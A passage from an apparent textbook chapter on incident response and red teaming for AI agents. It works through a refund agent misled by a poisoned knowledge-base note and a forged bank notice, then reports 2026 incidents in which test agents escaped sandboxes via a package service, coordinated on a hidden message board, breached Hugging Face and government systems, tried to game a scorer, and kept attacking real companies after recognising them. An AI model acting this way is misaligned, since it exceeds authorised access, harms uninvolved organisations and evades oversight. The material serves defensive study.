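Staff begin with triage, confirming that there is an incident, judging its scope and giving it a priority. The retailer has lost only £540, but the refund tool is still running and could repeat the mistake all day, so the priority should be high. Nobody can tell yet whether this is an attack. OWASP's guide, written for security practitioners who may know little about generative AI, gives diagnostic criteria for each layer of an AI system to help separate AI incidents from ordinary security incidents.

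Containment limits the damage before anyone knows the cause. Several measures are available, and each works against a different problem:

- Disabling the refund tool stops the agent from making payments, whatever led it to make them. The agent can still answer questions.
- Revoking the agent's credentials also stops a thief who has copied them and is using the payment system directly.
- Restoring an earlier model helps if the behaviour arrived with new weights. It wouldn't help here if the cause is in the knowledge base, because the earlier model would read the same notes.

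The on-call engineer disables the refund tool, which the retailer's policy allows without asking anyone. In CoSAI's sample division of duties, an engineer takes a model offline, an incident commander is accountable for that action, and lawyers are consulted. That process seems too slow for a refund tool in the middle of the night.

Some containment measures destroy evidence, so CoSAI recommends making forensic copies first, including of the model's weights and the database it searches. The engineer can disable the refund tool at once because this erases nothing, but should make sure a copy exists before deleting a suspicious note or clearing an agent's memory.

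The retailer then checks the logs and finds that the agent retrieved the same solved-case note in all six cases, which contained an instruction to refund the entire order if any item was returned. The note's history shows that an employee had pasted the instruction from a customer's email three weeks earlier, and that a colleague had approved it, believing it was company policy. The customer who wrote the email received one of the six payments. The other five recipients had done nothing wrong, and the retailer would have accused them unfairly if it had looked only at the payments.

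The next step would normally be to reproduce the fault. Microsoft describes replaying events as the basis of traditional incident response, but a replay is unreliable with a language model. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different word early in the output can change everything after it, including whether the agent calls the refund tool. The replay may also differ if someone has since edited a note or updated the model.

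Suppose the logs contain 200 refund requests in which the agent read the bad note, and it overpaid on six of them, or 3 per cent. If an investigator replays one of these requests 30 times in a test copy, there is a 40 per cent chance that the agent never overpays. The investigator would need 99 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. Failing to reproduce the fault therefore doesn't mean that the log is wrong. CoSAI calls it essential to preserve the model's raw output, since nobody can count on producing it again.

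Enough replays can still reveal the cause. The investigator could run the request 500 times with the note and 500 times without it. If the agent overpays about 15 times with the note and never without it, the note is almost certainly the cause. If the rate were still 3 per cent without the note, the chance of 500 runs without an overpayment would be less than one in a million.

To repair the fault, the retailer removes the note, rebuilds the search index that contained it, and changes the payment check to compare amounts. The last change matters most because it also protects against similar notes in future. CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the attack after a repair, then restoring service in phases under closer monitoring. The retailer could bring the refund tool back with a £20 limit for a week. CoSAI also suggests a review within one or two weeks that focuses on the system's faults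 and doesn't blame anyone, which may encourage the employee who pasted the email to explain how it happened.

The retailer must also work out whom to notify. It has to tell the five innocent customers about the overpayment, and if the agent had leaked personal details, the law might require it to notify those affected and a regulator. CoSAI recommends getting legal advice, and points out that all 50 US states have their own breach notification laws and that the EU has separate rules for critical infrastructure, financial institutions and personal data. Outsiders may need to protect themselves long before the repair is complete, even though lists of response steps often put notification last.

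### The Services Australia case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. OpenAI later told the agency that the model had found a way to run commands on the portal's server through its public interface, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

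Documents released by the government on 23 November made the timing much clearer. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The breach happened on 18 June in the United States, when it was already 19 June in Australia.

| Australian date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
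| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September, 6 pm | The agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

More than 90 per cent of the time between the breach and the portal's shutdown passed before OpenAI sent its email. Services Australia's response took less than six days, including a day and a half before anyone saw the message.

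The agency had missed the intrusion. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach, he said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government has since released the review's recommendations but not its findings. Grzelak and colleagues list questionable file changes among the signs detection staff should look for, and a rule reporting any unexpected new file on the portal's server might have caught the test file in June. But the portal was an old system that held aggregate statistics, and an agency with limited staff could reasonably have put its best monitoring elsewhere.

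OpenAI had records of what its agent had done, but it identified the breach only in a retrospective review begun after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. That review covered billions of evaluation and training runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that by October, OpenAI was using about 7,000 dedicated GPUs to examine some 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. A company that had deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no logs from June to review.

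The 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email are harder to excuse. OpenAI had already documented the incident, and the agency needed to know that its server was open to anyone who discovered the same flaw. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. This reason has some merit, because most alerts are false and people would soon ignore warnings from a company that reported every suspicious log entry to every possible victim. But Kwon also told the inquiry that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", and he agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

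The choice of channel also caused delay. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia's address for security tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon explained that people at OpenAI had seen a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Services Australia also treated it largely as a technical matter. It spent several days confirming the vulnerability and then rated the incident "low" in impact. The rating described the harm fairly, but it gave staff little reason to tell ministers quickly that an AI agent had broken into a government website.

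OpenAI says that it now monitors models in real time during training and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. Kwon said this allowed the company to warn the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, though it is only one case, reported by the company itself.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that AI companies would have to report breaches under legislation planned for 2027. But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". If the deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, it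 could shorten a delay like OpenAI's 29 days, but not the 54 days before discovery. A company that dislikes reporting could also respond by searching its logs less often.

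## Red teaming and its exchange with the other components

Services Australia only learnt that its monitoring had missed an intruder because OpenAI wrote to tell it. An organisation can discover that kind of failure earlier by hiring a red team. Red teamers combine small weaknesses into one working attack, change their approach when a defence stops them, and find out whether the defenders notice.

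### A week of attacks on the support agent

Suppose the retailer brings in three testers who had no part in building the agent, as its release gate requires. Their goal is to obtain a refund they are not owed. They work on the test copy, which uses the dummy payment system but sends its logs to the retailer's usual monitoring staff. They have a week, a few customer accounts and some returned goods in the warehouse's records.

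One tester returns a £60 kettle and receives a £60 refund. She emails the agent to demand the money again, and it refuses, saying the refund has "already been sent". Her next email contains hidden instructions, which set off the injection classifier. The wording of the refusal then gives the testers the idea of forging a bank notice which states that the refund bounced and the shop must reissue it. She forwards the notice with a polite question, and in 12 of 40 tries the agent calls the refund tool again.

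The payment check lets these payments through because it compares each one only with the returned goods, and £60 matches the kettle both times. Its developers didn't program it to look up earlier payments. The alert for repeated refunds doesn't go off either, because it requires a third refund to the same account within 30 days, and the testers change accounts after the second. The monitoring staff learn of the attack on Friday, when the testers tell them.

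A scanner could have tested the agent, the check and the alert separately without finding much wrong. As Sinha and colleagues point out, a system can be vulnerable because of how its components interact, even if each component is secure. They add that engineers can also build a secure system from insecure components with the right controls. The retailer, for example, can control which payments its own code will accept.

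Grzelak and colleagues recommend attacking the whole product for the same reason, in a simulated environment that closely resembles the real one.

### Scanning, penetration testing and red teaming

A company that wants people to attack its system can also buy a penetration test. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) repeat a distinction from computer security between penetration testers, who actively look for vulnerabilities in a system, and red teamers, who model an adversary and examine the system from that adversary's point of view. The two overlap in practice because both need people who can break in. The costs in this table are invented and assume £800 per tester per day.

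| | Scanning | Penetration testing | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Report every flaw of a known kind | Find and demonstrate as many exploitable weaknesses as possible in an agreed system | Achieve a stated harm, as a particular attacker would |
| Method | Fixed checks, run by a tool | Experts work through the system with tools and by hand | People or adaptive tools take any route the rules allow, often without warning the defenders |
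| Repeatability | High, though probing a model gives only an estimate | Moderate, because testers follow a common method but differ in skill | Low for the search, higher for an attack once somebody has found it |
| Cost at the retailer | About £60 for a full run of test emails | £8,000 (10 working days) | £20,000 (25 working days, with planning and reporting) |

The retailer could run its 20 test emails every night for about 11 months for the price of the red team. It would learn very precisely how the agent handles those emails, but it still wouldn't know about the kettle.

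Published figures on the effort red teaming takes are patchy. Feffer and colleagues examined six public exercises from 2023 and earlier, on models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Two lasted six or seven months before release, whereas crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task. None of the organisations published the full cost, so outsiders have little basis for budgeting similar work.

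A tabletop exercise is cheaper. Staff talk through an invented incident without touching any system. In one of the scenarios NVIDIA suggests, somebody scans the internal network from a server that hosts a language model. Staff then have to say who is responsible for the model and whether that person would know if someone had changed it. A tabletop is good at exposing confusion about who does what. It would probably have missed the faulty payment check in the kettle case, because everyone taking part would have believed that the check worked.

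Software can also carry out some of the attacks. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes tools that generate attack text and revise it over many rounds, covering far more variants than people could try by hand. A person still has to choose the goal, and a tool that only writes emails won't reveal that the retailer's telephone staff can override the agent.

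*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) indicates that defences which pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt. Similarly, SecurityWeek reported in 2025 that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases.

### What Microsoft's red team did

Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018 and later widened the team's work from security to other harms, such as offensive output. In January 2025 the team published a white paper, *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. The team tries to imitate real attacks on complete products, and it describes every threat in the same terms so people can compare results from very different products.

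One of the paper's eight lessons is that attackers don't need to compute gradients to break an AI system, which fits what Apruzzese and colleagues found among phishers. Another is that red teaming differs from safety benchmarking. A benchmark can compare models on harms already defined, but a new product may cause harm in a way no benchmark covers.

In one of the paper's cases, the team attacked an application that used generative AI to process videos. The application relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, so an attacker could upload a specially made video that made the server send requests to the company's internal systems. This shows why testers should attack the whole product, but it is a weaker argument for red teaming over scanning, because a dependency scanner with a complete inventory could have reported the old version for a fraction of the cost.

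The paper is a team's account of its own work, and it offers lessons and selected cases rather than a full count of findings. It can't show how often the team found something a cheaper method would have missed, or how many of the flaws Microsoft fixed.

*PyRIT* (2024), which introduces Microsoft's open-source tool for automating parts of this work, describes one operation in more detail. Before Microsoft released its Phi-3 models, the red team spent six weeks preparing hundreds of prompts and prompt-image pairs and testing candidate models across 15 categories of harm. For part of the work, the tool sent a prepared set of prompts to a model and stored the replies, which is model probing as defined here. Microsoft then used the results to guide further safety training, and harmful output fell significantly in every category.

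*PyRIT* acknowledges that the percentages overstate how often ordinary users would see harmful output, because the testers wrote the prompts to provoke it. The fall in these percentages is more convincing if developers measure it on prompts they did not use in training.

Microsoft describes red teaming as the first step in identifying harms, followed by work to measure, manage and govern them. The retailer began with threat modelling, which makes sense for a company designing its own system. A central team that receives finished products from many departments may have to begin by attacking those products.

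### How findings travel at Google

Grzelak and colleagues describe how security teams at Google build on each other's results. Threat intelligence staff identify attackers and pass the attackers' methods to the red team, which uses them to build attack scenarios. When an attack works, the vulnerability management team writes an automated test for that weakness, and the detection team decides whether the remaining risk needs a new rule. Routine scanning frees the red team to look for new flaws. Red team exercises also give response staff practice.

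Three skilled people took most of a week to find the forged bank notice attack, but a machine can resend the notice every night for pennies. If the retailer doesn't automate this check, its next red team may spend days rediscovering the same attack.

Gavish's article shows how Google does this for indirect prompt injection in Workspace, its office software. New attacks come from human testers, automated tools, outside researchers and public reports, and all go into one catalogue. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates an earlier one, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to an owner.

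Google then uses software to generate variants of the attack and divides them into one set for training its defences and another for checking them. Engineers can also change a rule about which tools the agent may call in sequence, or block a known piece of text, much faster than they can retrain a model. Finally, they simulate the attacks with and without the improved defence and compare the results.

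Comparing results before and after a change is a sound way to measure a defence, but Gavish doesn't publish the measurements, and reports only that Google's model became significantly better at ignoring injected instructions. The article's one figure, a 75 per cent boost to the generation of synthetic data, measures the speed of the process rather than the safety of the product. The separate checking set consists of variants of known attacks, so a good score on it may be a poor guide to how well the model resists an attack from a new family.

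### The refund email, from finding to retest

The retailer's testers write a report containing the forged notice, the logs and the number of successful tries. The security lead reproduces the attack on Monday and assigns the finding to the payments engineer.

The threat model changes first. Its top threat had been a refund for goods that the sender keeps, but the testers found that a sender could also get a second refund for goods that had been returned. The engineers add this threat and look for the same mistake elsewhere. The check on lost parcels has it too, because the courier's record would support a second payment as well as the first. The search takes an hour, and the engineers would have missed the flaw in the lost-parcel check if they had only blocked the forged notice.

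The payments engineer then adds a spending limit in code. The retailer already has limits of £100 per refund and £5,000 per day, but an attacker could collect 83 refunds of £60 in a day without exceeding either. The new limit caps the total refunded for an item at the price the customer paid, whatever the reason given. The code has to reserve the money before paying it, because otherwise two emails that arrive in the same second could both pass the check.

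Google has built a demonstration agent for a similar job. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes how the agent reads a return request, calculates deductions and records an approved refund. Safeguards outside the model verify its actions. Google designed the system on the assumption that an attacker may manipulate the agent.

Some of the controls that Google recommends for agents would have done less against the forged notice. Google advises that each agent sign every change it makes to a database, so that an investigator can later prove which agent made it. The support agent would have signed both payments. Google Cloud describes a policy engine that blocks forbidden actions while an agent is running, such as deleting all of a company's databases. But refunding £60 for a kettle is permitted, and only the total is wrong, so a rule has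 to take account of earlier payments to catch the second one.

Refunds sometimes bounce, and the new limit means that an honest customer whose money went astray will have to wait for a member of staff to sort it out.

The engineer writes two regression tests, which developers rerun after each change to check that an old fault hasn't returned. The simpler one leaves out the model. It tries to refund the same kettle twice through the payment code and fails if the second payment goes through. One run is enough because this is ordinary code, though requests that arrive together need a separate trial. The other test adds the forged notice to the set of 20 known injection emails, which raises the full run from 5,980 trials to 6,279. Each new trial has to start with an order the retailer has already refunded, or the test would miss the fault.

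The monitoring staff add an alert for payments that the new limit blocks. One blocked payment is probably an honest mistake, but several similarly worded ones from different accounts in one day suggest that somebody is testing an attack. This alert would have caught the testers even though they changed accounts.

The release gate also needed a correction. Previously, the agent failed if an email led it to make a payment that neither the returns record nor the courier's record supported. The kettle payments would have passed, because the returns record supported each one separately. The gate now stops a release if the total paid for any item exceeds what the records support. The drill for monitoring staff now includes a planted repeat refund.

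The same testers return for a two-day retest. They know how the limit works and try to get around it, since resending the old email would show only that the engineer had blocked that email. They send pairs of requests at the same moment, ask for the refund in small parts, and claim that a returned parcel also got lost on its way to the customer. The limit holds, and the security lead closes the finding.

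The agent still accepts the forged notice in about 30 per cent of attempts. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording a flaw that nobody can patch as a class, and each working attack as a separate vulnerability. The retailer can then close the refund finding and keep prompt injection open as a residual risk. They compare such flaws to Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors. Manufacturers can't remove Spectre in general, so the industry patches specific attacks where it can and adds safeguards that make the rest harder to carry out.

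### More findings than repairs

The refund finding occupied several people for two weeks. If the retailer's testers, scanners and monitoring staff together produce 20 findings a quarter and its engineers can fix 8, the backlog grows by 12 each quarter. In the table, the retailer starts the year with no open findings.

| | Findings per quarter | Findings closed per quarter | Growth in backlog per quarter | Open after a year |
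|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20 | 8 | 12 | 48 |
| Twice as many findings | 40 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| Twice the capacity to repair | 20 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Eight repairs that each close 2.5 findings on average | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

With 48 findings open, the engineers would need six quarters to fix them all even if testing stopped. More testing alone removes no further risk, because a weakness remains exploitable until somebody repairs it. It may even increase risk slightly, since a longer list of working attacks is more attractive to thieves.

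More testing can still help the retailer choose what to repair. If the extra 20 findings include a flaw that exposes every customer's address, the engineers should fix it before a minor fault. The same eight repairs would then prevent more harm, but only if someone ranks the findings by harm and the engineers don't simply fix them in order of arrival.

The result in the last row is hard to achieve every quarter, but the spending limit did achieve it. The limit closed the kettle finding and the matching fault with lost parcels, and it would also have stopped some attacks that nobody had found yet. A filter that recognised the forged notice would have closed only one finding, and only until the testers reworded the notice.

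The number of findings is a poor measure of work. Two scanners may report the same outdated package, and a red team may describe one fault in the payment check as four separate attacks. Google's catalogue checks for duplicates before it assigns an owner, which keeps engineers from investigating the same problem twice.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, want organisations to track and rank findings, mitigate them, and verify that the mitigations don't cause new problems. Without these steps, they argue, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise". They also accept that an organisation needn't address every risk its testers identify. At the retailer, the head of payments could decide to leave a £2 rounding error unfixed for years, as long as somebody records the decision.

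### Findings from outsiders

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its products. Google has one for AI, which Gavish lists among the sources for the catalogue. Google also holds live hacking events where invited researchers can attack features before release. The results can go beyond fixes for individual flaws. For example, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes working with researchers through the bounty programme on classifiers that detect injected instructions.

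A bounty brings in people with skills and ideas that a small internal team lacks, and the company pays mainly for results. But outsiders choose what to attack, and many will look for whatever earns money quickly, so a harder attack that takes three weeks may go untried. Feffer and colleagues saw something similar in crowdsourced exercises, where some testers with little time kept attacking the same area because harmful output was easy to produce there.

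The retailer would have to run its bounty on the test copy. If it invited strangers to attack the live refund tool, a thief could keep quiet about each successful attack and claim to be a researcher if anyone noticed. Outsiders on a test copy can't easily show whether the night staff would respond to a real theft, so a bounty doesn't replace that part of a red team's work. The bounty reports also go into the same queue. If each quarter the bounty brings in 10 more valid findings and the engineers still fix 8, the backlog grows by 22.

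Researchers need some assurance that a company won't sue them for helping. Sinha and colleagues report that the usage policies of leading AI providers often don't protect good-faith security research. They recommend that companies grant reasonable legal protection and allow publication after a grace period, and that researchers stay within the agreed limits.

Reporting a flaw to one company may not keep it out of another company's models. Researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data and told OpenAI about it. According to Feffer and colleagues, OpenAI changed ChatGPT and its terms of use only after the researchers published their findings, 90 days after telling the company. Sinha and colleagues add that Google later released models with the same weakness. They think better coordination might have prevented this, although Google could have known about the flaw and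 decided it could wait.

### What the critics want to change

Feffer and colleagues argue that "red teaming" has become too vague to serve as a safety requirement. The six cases of red teaming they examined differed in purpose, in who did the testing and in what the organisations disclosed. Only half of the organisations published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they found. The 104 research papers they classified were no more consistent, covering methods that ranged from people typing hostile prompts to attacks on a model's training data. If a company announces only that it has red-teamed a model, the public can't tell what kind of testing it did.

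Feffer and colleagues found that all six exercises uncovered problematic behaviour, but that none led to a decision not to release the model and that the organisations often gave few details about what they had fixed. They suggest that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of its conflicting interests, while an external team may recommend it but lack the power to enforce it. The retailer's rule that the security lead may hold a release is one way to address this.

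"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" argues that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater". The criticism applies to red teaming as public documents define it, and the paper accepts that companies may use it effectively in private. The six exercises it examines date from 2023 and earlier, so they can't show how companies work now. The paper proposes a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise, such as which version of the model the team tested, what resources it had, and who will fix the problems.

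Majumdar and colleagues think current red teaming concentrates on flaws in individual models and neglects the systems and people around them. They propose also red teaming the whole system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. They argue that red teaming was originally meant to challenge a plan before anyone carried it out, and that many AI companies depart from this purpose by testing something already built.

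The kettle example supports Majumdar and colleagues' first point, since the most useful repair was in the payment code. Their second point would extend the term "red teaming" to more activities, whereas Feffer and colleagues complain that it already covers too many. Asking at the design stage whether an agent should pay refunds at all is valuable, but in the five-part scheme it belongs to threat modelling and policy. If the retailer called all of this red teaming, it would find it harder to say what its £20,000 had bought.

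Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt the habits of cybersecurity, such as agreeing on rules of engagement before the work begins. These rules set out the scope, the threat model, the red lines and the legal protections, as well as who will disclose what and when. At the retailer, the rules would allow testers to deceive the agent but not a real customer, and would include a number to call if an attack spreads beyond the test copy. Sinha and colleagues also want better tools, because much of the open-source software for attacking AI is research code that nobody regularly maintains.

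They don't claim that cybersecurity teams are ready for the job. In the literature review they use, none of the 69 papers on cyber red teaming described an attack on an AI component, while all 99 papers on AI red teaming did. A traditional team might have tested the retailer's servers thoroughly without writing the forged notice.

Some people oppose merging the two fields because they think AI differs so much from ordinary software that the structure of cybersecurity would hold back AI red teams at a time of rapid change. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the easiest route, whether it passes through a model or a web server. This is persuasive for an attacker who wants money from the retailer. It applies less to harms without an attacker, such as a chatbot giving bad advice to a distressed user, and for these Sinha and colleagues recommend bringing in specialists such as psychologists.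 Majumdar and colleagues, who also want to learn from cybersecurity, concede that its practices may not transfer fully to AI.

The critics' agreement on several points is weaker evidence than it looks, because their papers are not fully independent. Feffer, Sinha and Hoda Heidari worked on both the 2024 and the 2025 paper, and Majumdar and colleagues cite the 2024 paper for the claim that the field lacks a common definition.

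Defenders of red teaming can reply that a loose brief is part of its value. If the retailer had given its testers a complete checklist, they would have tried the listed attacks, which wouldn't have included the forged bank notice. Feffer and colleagues provide some of the best support for this. In all six of their cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods "seemed to miss". The word "seemed" is needed because the organisations didn't compare the methods fairly, with equal time and money, and may be more willing to publicise exercises that found something.

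The two sides disagree less than it appears, because testers can choose their own methods and still record who they were, what their goal was, how long they had and what they found. The retailer's team worked without a script and recorded all of this.

### When the red team finds nothing

Suppose another team spends a week on the repaired agent and gets no undeserved refund. The retailer then knows that these people, with this access, didn't find a way to get one in that time. It can't calculate an upper bound on the risk, as it could after 300 clean trials of one email, because the testers' attempts aren't a random sample of what attackers will try. An attacker may also have more than a week.

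The result also depends on the team's skill, because a poor team finds fewer flaws and so produces a cleaner report. One way to estimate how many flaws were missed is to hire two teams that don't communicate and compare their findings. Suppose the first team finds 10 flaws, the second finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The second team then found 4 of the first team's 10 flaws, or 40 per cent. If it also found about 40 per cent of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. Together the teams found 14, so about 6 remain undiscovered.

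Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but some are more obvious than others, and both teams will tend to find those. This makes their lists overlap more and the estimate too low. If neither team finds anything, the calculation produces no estimate.

A red-team report with no findings is more useful if it describes what the team tried. Feffer and colleagues recommend that reports list the important risks that the testers knowingly left untested. The retailer's report could state that the team spent 15 working days on attacks by email, had no access to the model's weights, and didn't try to add notes to the knowledge base or deceive the telephone staff. The head of payments can then see that nobody has tested two of the ways into the refund tool.

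## Breaches caused by security tests in 2026

The retailer's red team attacked a copy of the support agent that used a dummy payment system, so its successful attacks cost nobody any money. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that attacks from their own security tests had reached real companies uninvolved in the tests. In these tests, the agent was the attacker. To decide which safeguards a model needs, AI developers measure how well it can break into computers, usually with existing safeguards switched off so that they can see its full ability.

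### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of secret text, called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, but it could install software packages through an internally hosted OpenAI service that could reach the internet. Most of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The others used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

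OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the problem to May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the package service. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviours at about that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

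On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the flaw that had allowed the takeover and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July and set up a new message board later that day. OpenAI says its incident response leaders hadn't known about the old board or understood its importance, although responders had seen it eight days before the investigation. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises these missed warnings.

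On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, the model repository, that had been left exposed online, and posted them on the message board. From 11 to 13 July, agents used such credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production workers, which process datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected more credentials.

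Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. By then the attack had faded, because a large share of the agents had stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. Outside investigators couldn't establish why those agents stopped.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) followed on 16 July. It said an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion, but the company didn't know which model the system used. Hugging Face had used language models to pick out the warning signs and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The analysis failed at first because commercial models refused to process logs full of real attack commands. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own servers, and advises other defenders to have one ready before they need it.

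OpenAI learnt of the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's internal infrastructure. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, which neither company had worked out from its own records alone. Agents had first used the package service to reach the internet 55 days earlier.

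### How the account changed

OpenAI (2026) called the main model "pre-release" in its first public account, on 21 July. A week later it added that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI also wrote in the first account that the agents had broken in to obtain test solutions, but a later investigation cast doubt on this.

For that investigation, OpenAI invited in researchers from two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to derive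 the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

OpenAI set the investigation's dates and agreed its questions, which left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure and the effectiveness of the safeguards. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say that any important removals are noted there. The three investigators had six days on the premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the transcripts. They warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably. These problems affect conclusions about motive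 more than the rough number of agents, which the investigators could check against the message board.

### Anthropic's three cases, and others

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that provides test environments.

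Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, whose website shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In every run it recognised at some point that the system was real but continued.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company had no connection with the exercise.

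Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day and notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July. It had reached only two of the three organisations when it published its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The earliest incident happened in April. A correction on 3 August changed only the name of the evaluation in OpenAI's case.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs (about 8 per cent), whereas Anthropic's six amount to one in 23,500. The Institute counted unsanctioned actions and Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, so the two rates don't show that one set of agents was safer.

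Irregular was also involved in test incidents at Meta and Google. Sharing a contractor can be efficient, but if the contractor misunderstands what a network allows, the same mistake may affect several developers. Anyone counting these incidents also needs to avoid counting one twice or treating two as one. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later described incidents involving the Institute and Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

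METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is too many to attribute to one company's bad luck, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many runs the developers carried out.

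### How the tests were set up

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their arrangements in enough detail to compare them. The table combines each company's account with what Wijk and colleagues found about the instructions at OpenAI.

| | OpenAI, ExploitGym | Anthropic, tests with Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Covered uncontrolled outbound traffic, prohibited destinations and network activity that staff couldn't trace | Not reported; Anthropic says that a wholly fictional test can appear low-risk |
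| Network limits | No direct internet access; a shared package service could reach the internet | No internet access intended, but the machines had it |
| Authorisation rules | Agents had to use one specified flaw in the target; a list of forbidden systems is not reported | The prompt described a simulation and set no limits on where to look for the flag |
| Monitoring | Security alerts on the infrastructure; no monitoring of the agents' reasoning in these runs | Usual misuse monitoring switched off; a later review of transcripts found the incidents |
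| Contractor duties | Not reported; OpenAI ran the test internally | Not reported who had to check the network or watch the runs |

OpenAI had considered that an agent might misuse the network but, according to its report, had not expected separate runs to coordinate. This coordination let one agent's discovery help hundreds of others. A data flow diagram, as described under threat modelling, would have shown an arrow from every sandbox to the same package service, and another from that service to the internet.

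At Anthropic, the more basic problem was that two organisations wrongly believed a network had no internet access, when a single connection attempt from inside it could have disproved this. The prompt made matters worse by telling the model it had no internet access, which gave it some reason to treat any website it reached as part of the exercise.

### Bad configuration or bad behaviour?

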